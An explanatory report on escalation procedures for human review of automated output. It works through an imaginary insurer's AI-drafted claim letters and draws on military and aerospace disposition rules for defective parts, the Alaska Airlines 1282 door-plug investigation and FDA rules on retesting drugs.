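# Escalation Procedures in Human Oversight of Automated Systems

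## What an escalation procedure is and what it has to settle

An escalation procedure is a set of rules for handling an automated system's output after it fails a check. It specifies who looks at the failed item first, what that person may do with it, and when the decision must go to someone with more authority or expertise. Hospitals, factories and airlines had similar procedures long before they had AI. Companies that let AI write letters, approve payments or change software need them too, because some of the output will be wrong and somebody has to decide what to do about it.

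An escalation procedure is one part of human oversight, which *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) defines as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, usually while the system runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently. Appointing someone to do this settles little by itself. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, many organisations deploy automated systems without clearly telling that person when to step in. Operators can then be unsure whether they may challenge an output at all.

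### One letter, from check to release

An imaginary insurer uses AI to draft 2,000 claim letters a day. Software compares each draft with the customer's file and flags 100 of them. A reviewer reads those 100 and passes some on to a claims specialist. This volume is small by current standards. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* (2025) reported about 50,000 customer communications a day at the American insurer Allstate, most of them written by AI and checked by claims agents. Allstate disputed its own executive's account, and a spokesperson told Futurism (2025) that its employees are responsible for drafting and sending all customer emails. At the imaginary insurer's rate, 50,000 messages would mean 2,500 flags a day.

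One of the 2,000 drafts is a reply to a homeowner whose kitchen pipe burst. It offers $3,000 for the ceiling but refuses $6,000 for the floor, on the grounds that an older, slow leak had already rotted the boards and the policy excludes slow leaks. The refusal is wrong because this homeowner paid extra for an add-on that covers slow leaks.

A *check* is any test of an output, before or after release, by software or by a person. Here the software finds that the draft cites an exclusion which an add-on in the file changes, and it raises a *flag*. The flag means only that the item failed the check, and it may be a false alarm. The *reviewer*, the person who first decides what happens to a flagged item, now has to record a decision, or *disposition*. There are five to choose from:

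- *fix* the letter, so that it meets the requirement in full (manufacturers call this rework);
- *reject* it, so that this draft never goes out;
- *dismiss* the flag as a false alarm and send the letter unchanged;
- *accept it as is*, which means sending a letter with a known fault under someone's recorded authority;
- *escalate*, which passes the decision to a person or body with more authority or expertise.

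Accepting a known fault seems perverse when it costs the customer $6,000, but less so when it is a clumsy sentence. A reviewer may also be tempted to make a *repair*, which reduces a defect without removing it. Changing "does not cover" to "may not cover" is a repair, so someone with authority must still approve the letter before it goes out, just as they would the untouched draft.

Suppose the procedure works. The reviewer suspects that the add-on covers the floor but doesn't know whether it applies to a leak that began before the customer bought it. So the reviewer escalates to the specialist, the *recipient* named in the procedure as the person who must decide. The letter stays where it is in the meantime, because this insurer's *default outcome*, what happens to an item if nobody decides in time, is to hold it. The specialist reads the add-on, finds that it applies and answers by three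 o'clock. The reviewer corrects the letter, the software checks the new version, and the homeowner gets an offer of $9,000. If the software and the reviewer had both missed the original refusal and it had reached the homeowner, it would have been an *escape*.

### The questions the rules must answer

The reviewer in that account did not have to improvise because the insurer had already settled seven questions. For each question, the table describes the case in which the insurer never settled it.

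| Question | How the wrong letter goes out if the question is open |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes are allowed? | The reviewer's screen offers only "edit" and "send". The reviewer has no power to rule on cover, so softens the refusal to "may not cover" and sends it. |
| What happens after a fix? | The reviewer rewrites the paragraph on the floor correctly. The total at the foot still reads $3,000, and nobody runs the check again. |
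| When should the reviewer escalate? | The guidance is to escalate "significant" disputes. The reviewer sees claims of $50,000 every week, takes $6,000 to be minor and goes by the standard policy. |
| To whom? | The reviewer asks the team leader, who knows how letters should read but has no say over cover. The team leader finds the letter clear and polite. |
| With what information? | The specialist receives the letter without the add-on, compares it with the standard policy and confirms that the exclusion is there. |
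| By when? | The specialist puts the case behind more urgent ones. On the day the insurer promised an answer, the reviewer sends the draft to keep the promise. |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The specialist is ill. The mail system sends whatever is still waiting at six o'clock, a setting that someone chose so that customers would not wait. |

The people in the right-hand column aren't lazy. The team leader answered the reviewer's question, and the specialist's comparison was accurate. Telling them to be more careful would do little to fix most of the problems in the table.

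If the default in the last row is to hold every letter until someone answers, it needs a time limit and someone to chase the answer, because delay can also cause harm. The law firm McGuireWoods points out that the American state insurance regulators' model law lists failure to "act reasonably promptly" on claims communications as an unfair practice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar list for AI systems that write software. Each flag should come with a named owner of the decision, the evidence behind it, a verdict the owner is able to give, a statement of what has paused, and the event that restarts work. Without these, Jarmak writes, a flag is "only a notification", which can go unread, be passed between teams or leave work suspended indefinitely. The list does not include a time limit, though that would seem to be the obvious remedy for indefinite suspension.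 This is engineering advice, and Jarmak has not measured how many defects such a route stops.

Several of these questions were unsettled in Polish job centres, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Because these problems occurred together, we can't tell how much the missing guidelines alone contributed. The case does show that formal authority to override an algorithm can have little practical effect.

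### False alarms, misses and faults in the system itself

A check can flag a good letter, which is a false alarm, or pass a bad one, which is a miss. Which is worse depends on the work. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment and annoys a customer with a screening system that overlooks a breast cancer. The reviewer sees the false alarms, but the misses are among the 1,900 letters that never reach the reviewer, so escalation rules for flagged letters don't apply to them.

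*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes as its baseline that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. The same rates give a rough estimate for the insurer. Of its 100 flagged letters, 80 would be bad and 20 fine. Those 80 would be 80% of all the bad letters, so another 20 would go out unflagged. The reviewer would correct 64 of the 80. If the other 16 also went out, customers would receive 36 bad letters that day, and the reviewer would have checked nearly half of them.

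The simulation also varied the AI's detection rate. With detection cut to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target when people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, and 25 did when people also continued ordinary review of other cases. With perfect detection, the counts were 21 and 27. Ordinary review combined with 60% detection therefore beat perfect detection alone, because even perfect detection caught only the errors that the model assumes AI can detect. These results come from assumed rates, not observations of caseworkers, but the same reasoning applies in practice, so someone has to read some unflagged letters.

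As the AI improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. The insurer's 20 false alarms come from 1,900 good letters, a rate of about 1%. If the AI improves until only 10 letters a day are bad and the check stays the same, it will flag 8 bad letters and about 21 good ones. Most flags are now false, and the reviewer gets used to dismissing them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, also encourages the reviewer to dismiss flags when the draft reads well. Larger volumes produce more false alarms at the same rate. Jarmak notes that a 1% false-alarm rate yields 10,000 false alarms from a million harmless actions.

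Suppose that this morning the reviewer has correctly fixed eleven letters that ignored an add-on. The same fault is probably in letters that the software did not flag, and correcting a twelfth will not help the customers who receive those. Someone has to decide whether the AI should be writing letters about policies with add-ons at all, and a reviewer who can only act on the letter on the screen can't do that. That decision requires *stop authority*, the right to halt the whole system rather than reject one item. Langer and colleagues also list stopping a system and overriding its output as separate ways to intervene, and the EU's AI Act provides for both.

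A halt can cover only part of the work. Jarmak wants the rules to state whether a flag pauses one action, the AI's whole run, one body of code or every AI system at work. Stopping everything lets one doubtful case block harmless work elsewhere, but without any pause, a reviewer's rejection may come after the damage is done. The insurer could hold only the letters on policies with add-ons and send the rest.

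### Why evidence from control towers and power plants counts, and how far

Much of what we know about escalation comes from high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organisations*, a literature review for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines them as organisations that sustain almost error-free performance in hazardous conditions where mistakes could be catastrophic. Researchers at Berkeley began studying them in the mid-1980s, and Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names the first three: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

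Several of the habits the researchers found there are, in effect, escalation rules. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency they move to whoever has the expertise, regardless of rank. Managers leave operating decisions to the people close to the work, keep watch, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. On the carriers, a second crew member observes what the first one does.

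*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) traces these industries' methods to decades of operation, accidents and changing regulation. Businesses that use AI to write letters don't have a comparable record yet, which is the main reason to look at what other industries have learned.

Roberts concedes that the researchers still don't agree on a definition, and that most studies start with organisations the researchers already believe to be reliable. A habit found in all of them might also be found in unreliable organisations. The early researchers also didn't know the history of the practices they observed, so some of those practices may have outlived their purpose. Roberts illustrates this with a probably apocryphal army story about a gun crew in which one soldier always stood aside with his fist clenched, until a veteran explained that the soldier's job had been to hold the horses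 when horses still pulled the guns.

The bigger problem is with the comparison to AI, and part of it is the volume of output to review. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. At four minutes a letter, 100 flagged letters take 400 minutes, or about one person's working day. If the AI starts drafting 4,000 letters and the check flags the same share, the reviewer needs 800 minutes. Half the flagged letters then go unread, or each gets half the attention. Naito cites research showing that when a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners get per application, they search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

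Naito's argument is about places where anyone may submit work, so the volume can grow regardless of the number of reviewers. An insurer receives only as many claims as its customers make, and it can probably hire enough people to keep up. AI developers are in a harder position. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of them. At that ratio, the carrier deck's rule of a second pair of eyes is not workable.

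The other half is that "correct" is often less clearly defined. In Naito's example, someone reading a thermometer already knows that the reading is a temperature and what to compare it with. Someone reading AI-written text must first work out whether each passage is a calculation, an inference or an opinion, because each is judged by a different standard. The homeowner's letter mixes all three. The $3,000 is either right or wrong, the refusal rests on a reading of the policy that two specialists might dispute, and whether the apology is warm enough is a matter of taste.

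Careful instructions only partly solve this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade text, describes items that have more than one "correct" rating depending on how the rater reads the instructions. Its examples include factuality as well as helpfulness and toxic language. The EDPS advises that where a task has no clear right answer, the operator needs criteria for a good decision. Without them, one reviewer at the insurer can send a letter that another would escalate, and neither will have broken a rule.

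## The permitted outcomes for an item that fails a check

The five outcomes open to the insurer's reviewer closely resemble the ones manufacturers use for defective parts. The US Department of Defense's *Corrective Action and Disposition System for Nonconforming Material* (1986), or MIL-STD-1520C, gives a detailed version. It applied to parts and supplies that a contractor had made for the government and that didn't match the contract or the drawings. It excluded software, so its rules would need adapting for AI output. It is useful here because it separates the outcomes one person may choose alone from those that need someone else's agreement.

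The department's policy was to reject any item that departed from the contract unless the government judged that accepting it was in the government's best interests.

### What the first reviewer could decide alone

If an inspector found that a bracket's bolt hole was not the 8 mm specified in its drawing, the contractor had to tag the bracket conspicuously and keep it out of production. If the decision was going to a board, the contractor also had to put the bracket in a separate storage area, protected against unauthorized removal. There were exceptions for items too large or awkward to move.

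A member of the contractor's quality staff then carried out a preliminary review, with help from colleagues if necessary. There were five possibilities:

1. Scrap the part, if it was obviously unfit for use and rework or repair would cost too much. A badly cracked bracket would go this way.
2. Rework it, if that would remove the defect completely. A 7 mm hole can be drilled out to 8 mm.
3. Return it to the supplier, for example because the supplier had used the wrong alloy.
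4. Repair it by a *standard repair procedure*, a documented method that the board and the government had both approved in advance. If the hole was 9 mm, the method might be to fit a sleeve.
5. Refer it to the Material Review Board, if none of the first four applied.

The reviewer could not release a bracket with a 9 mm hole on the grounds that it would probably hold.

Whether a fix counts as rework or repair determines who has to agree to it. Rework makes the bracket match the drawing, so there is no departure to approve, though someone still has to check that the rework succeeded. Fitting a sleeve is a repair because the drawing doesn't show one, even if the sleeve makes the bracket just as strong. Unless a standard procedure covered the repair, the government's approval was good for one use only.

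"Use-as-is", the manufacturers' term for accepting as is, had a narrow definition too. It meant that an item with only minor defects was usable for its intended purpose in its existing condition. A defect was minor if it did no harm to any of the following:

- health or safety
- performance
- interchangeability, reliability or maintainability
- effective use or operation
- weight or appearance, where these mattered

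A defect was major if it wasn't minor, rework couldn't eliminate it, and repair couldn't reduce it to a minor one. The grade therefore depended on what would remain after the feasible work, so an alarming defect with an easy remedy might not count as major. Several minor defects in one item could add up to a major one.

The board had to include a chair from the contractor's quality department and an engineer from the part of the company responsible for the product's design. It could add others, and the contractor had to choose members for their technical competence. The board could order scrapping, rework, return or a standard repair on its own authority, but it could only make recommendations to the government about other repairs or about using a part as is. If a major defect remained and the contractor still wanted to deliver the part, the board could request a waiver from the government's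 contracting officer. In the meantime, nobody could use the part or work on it further unless the government had authorised this or approved a way of controlling the part.

### Who may accept a defect today

The department cancelled MIL-STD-1520C "without replacement" in February 1995, according to the notice in PPI's *MIL STD- Corrective Action and Disposition System for Nonconforming Material* (1995). An industry standard, SAE International's *National Aerospace and Defense Contractors Accreditation Program Requirements for Corrective Action* (1995), took over the title the following month. SAE cancelled that standard in 2017. Aerospace manufacturers now work to a broader quality standard, AS9100. The industry's standards group, IAQG (2026), listed revision D, published in 2016, as the current edition in February 2026.

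A new standard, IA9100, is due to replace AS9100, which builds on the general quality standard ISO 9001. A new edition of ISO 9001 came out on 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). A month earlier, Lube's *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change* (2026) predicted that IA9100 would come out in late 2026 or early 2027. Lube's list of the main changes, which includes information security and counterfeit parts, doesn't mention who may accept a defect, so the present rule will probably survive.

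Under SAE International's *AS9100D*, a company may use a defective product as is, or repair it, only after approval from an authorised representative of the organisation responsible for the design, or from someone to whom that organisation has delegated the authority. If the defect also departs from the contract, the customer must authorise the use or repair too. This is looser than the 1986 scheme, in which every use-as-is decision went to the government.

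The US Air Force found AS9100 too loose for satellites and rockets. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Space and Launch Requirements Addendum to AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (2018) explains that AS9100 describes what a quality system must include but not how to do it, which risks leaving out practices that military space programmes depend on. The addendum brings back most of the 1986 scheme, including the preliminary review and the board. It is evidence that an experienced buyer wanted these rules, but not of how well they work, because it gives no figures on how many bad parts the scheme stopped.

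None of these documents explains why the first reviewer may scrap a part but not accept one, though the consequences of the two mistakes suggest a reason. Scrapping a sound bracket loses the contractor the price of the bracket, which appears in the scrap costs that the 1986 standard required contractors to record. If the reviewer accepts a weak bracket instead, the shipment leaves on time and nobody notices the mistake until the bracket fails in someone else's aircraft. A reviewer with a delivery due is therefore much more tempted to accept a weak part than to scrap a sound one. Removing the power to accept prevents that mistake, and the reviewer can still send a doubtful part to the board.

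Deciding what to do with a failed part also requires design knowledge. An inspector can measure a hole in the bracket but can't tell from the part why the designer chose 8 mm or what loads the design assumes, which is presumably why the board must include a design engineer. Wang (2012), in *Requirements for Supplier Material Review Authority*, made a similar distinction for suppliers to Boeing's defence business. Staff who documented defects and verified the results needed a high school diploma and a year's relevant experience, while those who decided what to do with the part needed a relevant engineering degree.

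Several rules protect this division from deadline pressure. The Air Force addendum requires quality staff to have a documented way to report undue pressure, such as pressure over cost or schedule. Boeing's *MRB Quality Requirements* (2005) told suppliers that it would hold any part proposed for use-as-is until the supplier had investigated the root cause, so accepting a defect was no longer a quick option. Wagner (2025), in *Update on the 9104 Series, 9101, and 9100 Transition*, explained that under certification rules then nearing release, a company that knowingly shipped defective product without a proper disposition would have its certificate suspended if a complaint about it proved true.

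### Sorting the insurer's letters

For letters, the closest equivalent to the design authority is whoever owns the requirement that the letter breaks. At the imaginary insurer, that is the claims specialist for questions of cover and the legal department for wording it has prescribed. A fault is minor if it would not change what the customer receives or does next. A clumsy sentence is normally minor, but a wrong appeal deadline is not.

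| What the reviewer finds | Disposition | Who decides | What happens to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software reports a missing claim number, but the number is in the heading. | Dismiss | The reviewer, who records why the flag was wrong | It goes out unchanged. |
| The customer's name is misspelt. | Fix | The reviewer | It goes out after a new check. |
| The draft answers another customer's claim. | Reject | The reviewer | It never goes out, and the reviewer orders a new draft. |
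| Offers must state a payment date, but the payment system is down and the draft has none. | Repair, using a pre-approved sentence | The reviewer, while the approval lasts | It goes out with a promise to confirm the date within five working days. |
| A sentence is clumsy, but the legal department has fixed its wording. | Accept as is | The legal department | It waits for a recorded approval. |
| The draft may be wrong about what the policy covers. | Escalate | The claims specialist | It waits for an answer. |
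| Two documents in the file contradict each other. | Escalate | The claims specialist | It waits until the specialist decides which one applies. |

The reviewer reaches the "accept as is" row by escalating, since accepting is one of the answers the legal department can give. "Reject" applies to the draft, not the claim. This is worth stating on the reviewer's screen, because people in an insurance office could easily take "reject" to mean refusing the claim.

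The last row also has a precedent in manufacturing. Under the Air Force addendum, a part that matches the purchase order but not the latest engineering drawing goes on hold until someone resolves the conflict. The add-on caused the same kind of problem in the homeowner's letter.

Nobody at the insurer could properly accept that letter as is. Wrongly refusing $6,000 is a major fault because it changes what the homeowner receives. It also departs from the insurer's contract with the homeowner, who hasn't agreed to the change. In the military scheme, the buyer sees the defect and can refuse it, but an insurance customer sees only the finished letter. The specialist therefore has to protect the customer's interest as well as the insurer's, which is a good reason not to give the specialist a target for closing cases quickly.

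Dismissal is the row with no equivalent in the manufacturing lists. Those lists cover only parts already found to be defective, so they include no outcome for false alarms. A factory can often tell whether a part is defective by measuring the hole again. The insurer's software raises 20 false alarms in every 100 flags, and the reviewer needs a way to dismiss them.

Dismissal is also the easiest outcome to misuse, because it is the only one that lets the reviewer send a flagged letter unchanged without asking anyone. A reviewer who isn't allowed to accept a known fault can get the same result by calling the flag false. Wang's rules for Boeing suppliers offer a partial safeguard. Suppliers had to keep cancelled defect records, state the reason for each cancellation, and number all records without gaps so that a missing one would be noticeable. The insurer can do the same with dismissed flags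 and have a second person read a sample of them.

### When one button covers several outcomes

Review tools for AI output often offer fewer choices than this. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building AI agents, includes a component that pauses an agent before it acts so that a person can review the action. In version 1.0, released in October 2025, the person can approve the action, edit it, or reject it with an explanation. These choices are enough to control what the agent does next, but they leave a poor record of what the person decided. "Approve" can mean that nothing was wrong, or that something was wrong and the person allowed it anyway. "Edit" can mean a fix, a repair, or a completely different decision. There is no option to pass the matter to someone else, so developers who want one have to build it.

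GitHub's code scanning, which checks software for security flaws, comes closer to the factory scheme. A developer who dismisses an alert must pick a reason, and the reasons include "false positive" and "won't fix". The record therefore distinguishes what this report calls a dismissal ("false positive") from an acceptance as is ("won't fix"). Authority is less divided than in the factory scheme, because the same developer can pick either reason unless the organisation has turned on a second approval.

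Suppose the insurer's reviewer has two buttons, "approve" and "edit and approve". For the day described earlier, the log lists 64 of the 100 flagged letters as edited and 36 as approved. Suppose also that 50 of the edits corrected typing errors and 14 changed what the insurer would pay.

The log doesn't separate the 14 edits that changed a decision on cover from the 50 that corrected typing errors. If the reviewer had no authority over cover, 14 customers received decisions from someone who wasn't entitled to make them. Some of those decisions were probably right, but the insurer doesn't know which letters to check. It also doesn't know that its AI gets cover wrong 14 times a day in the flagged letters alone. If the supplier then updates the AI and the typing errors disappear, the number of edits falls from 64 to 14. This looks like a 78% improvement, even though the AI is no better at reading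 policies.

The 36 approvals are no clearer. Twenty were false alarms and 16 were bad letters that went out. The reviewer may have missed the faults in those 16, or may have seen them and decided that they didn't matter. The log doesn't show which, so the insurer can't tell from it whether the reviewer needs better training or more time, or a reminder of who may accept a fault.

Boeing's suppliers had to keep a record that staff could use to answer such questions. Wang required a description of each defect (for instance, the part's actual and required condition), the name of whoever decided, and a code that distinguished use-as-is, repair, rework and scrap. Staff had to be able to search by code and by name. The record also had to show who made any later change to it, when, and what they changed. For letters, software can capture much of this automatically by saving the draft before and after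 the edit.

Software can also enforce part of the division of authority. The insurer could let the reviewer edit the text freely but lock the amount and the decision, so that changing either one sends the letter to the specialist. LangChain's component has a simple version of this, which lets the developer allow approval and rejection of an action but forbid edits. A lock wouldn't catch every case, because changing "does not cover" to "may not cover" alters the letter's meaning without changing the amount or the decision field. The reviewer would still have to record that edit as a repair, and someone would have to compare a sample of drafts with the letters sent.

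### Pre-approved repairs for cheap output

These rules may seem excessive for a letter that costs a few cents to draft. An insurer can't hold a meeting about every missing payment date the way a defence contractor can convene a board over an aircraft part. If following the rules takes too long, reviewers will find ways round them, most easily by dismissing the flag.

A reviewer can reject drafts much more freely than a factory inspector can scrap brackets, because rejecting a draft wastes almost no material or labour. But a new draft often won't fix the problem. For example, if the payment system is down, the next draft won't have a payment date either.

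The 1986 standard provided for preliminary review because some defects don't justify a board and staff can deal with them more cheaply where they find them. The standard repair procedure extended this to recurring defects that would otherwise have needed the board and the government every time. The contractor developed the repair method, the board agreed to it, and the government approved it once for repeated use under defined conditions. Those conditions had to include an expiry date, a limit on the number of uses, or both. The contractor recorded the dates and the number of uses and reviewed the procedure periodically, and the government could withdraw its approval.

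Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 100 flags that day go to other people for a decision, taking 150 minutes of their time at 15 minutes each. If six of the ten are letters without a payment date, one approved sentence covers all six, and the daily total falls to 60 minutes. The approval might run until 30 April or for 120 letters, whichever comes first. At six letters a day, the reviewer would reach the letter limit after 20 working days. Someone would then have to ask why the payment system still isn't supplying dates.

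Without a limit, that question might never come up, because the sentence would become a normal part of the letters and after a year nobody would remember it was a stopgap. The 1986 standard dealt with a related problem in its use-as-is rules, which required anyone accepting a defect to consider whether the drawing or specification should change. If the legal department keeps approving the same clumsy sentence, it should either rewrite the sentence or set the software to stop flagging it.

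The Air Force addendum requires the contractor to track repeated defects and document how it sets the threshold for creating a standard procedure. The threshold may depend on how often the defect occurs, how severe it is and what it would cost to design it out. The addendum also warns that staff who informally copy the steps from an earlier, similar repair can copy its mistakes too. Reviewers who paste in a sentence from an earlier letter run the same risk, particularly if the earlier customer had a different policy.

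The addendum is too strict for the insurer in one respect. Under the 1986 rules, the first reviewer could do any rework that eliminated the defect, but under the addendum even rework at this stage must follow an approved procedure. The extra caution is reasonable for the Air Force, which can't repair a satellite in orbit. The insurer would gain little from an approved procedure for correcting a misspelt name, because it can send a second letter.

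Pre-approval works for the payment date because the same sentence suits every letter with that fault. It would not have worked for the homeowner's floor, because whether the add-on applied depended on its terms and on when the leak began, which will differ for the next customer.

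## Fixing an item and checking it again

Before releasing an item they have fixed, a reviewer must check whether the original fault is gone and whether the fix has caused a new one. Repeating the test that the item failed checks only for the original fault. In January 2024 an airliner lost part of its fuselage because factory staff had inspected the part they fixed but not the part they opened to reach it.

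The aircraft was a Boeing 737-9 that Alaska Airlines had received the previous October. Flight 1282 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew out. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where a few airlines have an extra emergency exit. This one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely back at Portland. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that all four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

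### Five rivets and four bolts

The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023 with the plug closed and bolted. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. A supplier to Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had installed them, so Spirit's mechanics at Renton had to replace them.

The checks on the rivets worked. On 6 September a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit signed to say they had replaced the rivets. A Boeing inspector found them "just painted over". Spirit later said the mechanic had confused this aircraft with another. Two days after the sign-off, Spirit tried to accept the damage as is, and Boeing refused that too.

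Spirit needed the plug open to replace the rivets, and only Boeing staff could open it, which meant removing the four bolts. Boeing's rules therefore required a *removal record*, an entry in the production system that cancels the earlier approval of the disturbed part and lists the steps for restoring it and who must sign for each one. With a removal record, the job would not have been complete until an inspector had approved the closed plug.

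On the morning of 18 September, someone opened the plug without creating the record. Spirit then replaced the rivets. On the evening of 19 September, someone closed the plug without putting the bolts back. A photograph that Boeing employees exchanged at about 6:39 that evening, while discussing the cabin interior, shows the closed plug with three of the four bolt positions empty and the fourth out of view.

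The next day, a Boeing inspector gave final approval to the job that included the rivets. She told investigators that this meant checking that every step of the rivet work had a signature. It did not involve looking at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. Her paperwork did not mention the plug, so it was in order.

The aircraft made 154 flights before the accident, according to Gates and Cornwell of the Seattle Times in *Inside Boeing's factory lapses that led to the Alaska Air blowout*. The plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice on a routine walk round the aircraft.

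### Why nobody created the record

One possible explanation is that people thought opening a plug was different from removing it. Boeing's instruction was titled "Perform Part or Assembly Removal", but it also applied to loosening or partly removing a part, so it covered opening the plug. Workers had to find this in more than 50 pages that linked to other instructions and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record.

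The day before the plug was opened, managers discussed the job in an internal message log. One entry included the reminder, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." Gates and Cornwell, who obtained an unredacted copy, report that the managers were trying to work out whether the plug could "just merely be opened" or had to be removed. The reporters infer that the managers wrongly believed opening it required no record.

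That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The supervisor mentioned in the entry told the NTSB that she had been trying to find out what kind of door the fuselage had so she could assign the right people. All five door-team members investigators interviewed had created removal records before, and even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one. The NTSB never learned who opened the plug, so it couldn't determine whether that person misunderstood the rule. It concluded that the instruction was too unclear for workers to apply consistently, and that poor training made a mistake more likely.

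Only one member of the 24-person door team regularly opened plugs, and he normally created the record himself, but he was on leave on both days. A lead on the team recalled telling the door manager that a plug needed special tools, which he didn't have. Boeing later found records of staff opening or removing a plug on 62 occasions since 2018, but this count leaves out any occasions that nobody recorded.

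Boeing's tracking of the work also drew attention to the rivets and away from the plug. Staff used the message log to get help with delayed jobs, and it was separate from the production system that held the official records. While the rivets remained unrepaired, staff escalated the job in the log, first to second-level managers and then to the level that included the director. On 18 September, someone noted in the log that a mechanic was opening the door, and the job went back down a level. Staff had escalated the job to get access to the rivets, and the escalation ended once the door was being opened. Nobody had the job of making sure the plug was properly closed afterwards.

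The door team worked the day shift, but the plug was still open when the evening shift took over on 19 September. The crews on duty were waiting to finish the interior, and none of them had training on plugs. Gates and Cornwell quote an interiors manager's text from that evening: "I need to be done tonight." A plug without bolts would have looked closed to anyone who didn't work on doors.

A second safeguard failed. When the inspection that found the bad rivets had to stay open, Boeing staff signed off every step except the last. They should have marked each step to be repeated around the plug. The NTSB thinks repeating the inspection, which included looking for open holes, might have revealed the missing bolts.

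The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said Boeing "relied on a single point of failure" (Michigan Public, 2025). The instructions for closing the plug and the inspection afterwards both depended on one person remembering to create one record.

### Ten years of corrections that nobody tested

Boeing had known for at least ten years that its staff had trouble with the instruction. It made 11 substantial revisions to the instruction between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and Boeing had reported nine of these itself. Boeing also sent staff 12 alerts about the instruction from 2020 to 2023, including a reminder about removal records eight weeks before someone opened the plug.

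The revisions seem to have made the problem worse. A Boeing executive explained that when people failed to follow the instruction, the company clarified it or added information, which made it increasingly complicated. This is an easy mistake to make, because each addition probably answered a real question, but a mechanic who needed to open a door had to read through all the additions.

The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections. In audits at Renton in the year to September 2023, it alleged 68 violations but did not specifically cite the instruction in any of them. It also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see.

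The corrections needed a recheck, as the rivets did, because Boeing could issue a new version of the procedure or hold a training session and still not know whether mechanics had started creating the records. The NTSB recommended that Boeing evaluate whether its corrective actions work. That is difficult because a search of the records doesn't reveal missing ones. Investigators discovered the missing record in this case only because the door plug came off. Finding others would require comparing the work on the aircraft with the paperwork.

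Since the accident, Boeing has revised the instruction again and allowed only staff with extra training to start a removal record. This should produce better records, but restricting who can start one doesn't help if a mechanic doesn't realise that a record is necessary. Boeing and Spirit's redesign of the plug is more promising, because even a crew that had never heard of removal records would discover that something was wrong. It adds devices that hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers can't install the wall panels until those devices are engaged. Cords keep the removed bolts hanging in view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to aircraft in 2026.

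### Checking everything the fix touched

The same kind of mistake can happen with a letter. Suppose the imaginary insurer's software fills in names and addresses from the customer's file, and the reviewer has to disconnect the draft from the file to correct the paragraph about the floor. The reviewer corrects it, reruns the failed check, and the letter passes, but the reviewer forgets to reconnect the file. That afternoon the homeowner, who has moved out while builders replace the kitchen, gives the insurer a temporary address. Because the draft is still disconnected, the letter offers the right amount but is sent to the empty house instead of the temporary address.

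The insurer has an advantage over Boeing because its software can compare the letter and its settings before and after the fix and list every difference. Nobody has to remember to report that they disconnected the file. The software can then run all the checks again, which takes little effort for a letter. It should also cancel any approval that the changes affect, as a removal record does. If the claims specialist approved the wording on cover and the reviewer then shortened it, the specialist hasn't approved the version that the customer will receive.

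Rerunning every check still misses faults that none of them covers. If no check compares the address with the file, the software will list the disconnected file as a change but still pass the letter, so someone has to read the list.

### Retesting in drug laboratories

When someone repeats a check, the item may pass the second time by luck. Drug manufacturers have strict rules about repeating tests because their laboratory tests can go wrong and a batch of medicine is expensive to throw away.

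Suppose a tablet must contain between 90% and 110% of the amount of drug on its label, and a test gives 89%. Either the batch is too weak or the laboratory made an error. The manufacturer would prefer the second explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains how to investigate. The guidance isn't binding, though it explains regulations that are.

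The analyst who ran the test should keep the test solutions, if they are stable, and tell the supervisor. If the analyst made an obvious error, such as spilling some of the sample, they should write it down immediately and stop the test. They shouldn't finish it to see whether they like the result.

The supervisor then looks for an error, without assuming there was one, by going through the method with the analyst and examining the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference materials. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, a new test result replaces the old one, which stays on file with an explanation. Otherwise the company's quality unit leads a full investigation of both the factory and the laboratory.

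A retest uses more of the original sample. It is appropriate when, for example, the investigators suspect a faulty instrument or a mistake in diluting the sample. The FDA says it is often important for a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do the retest. The company must decide the maximum number of retests in advance and can't change it after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

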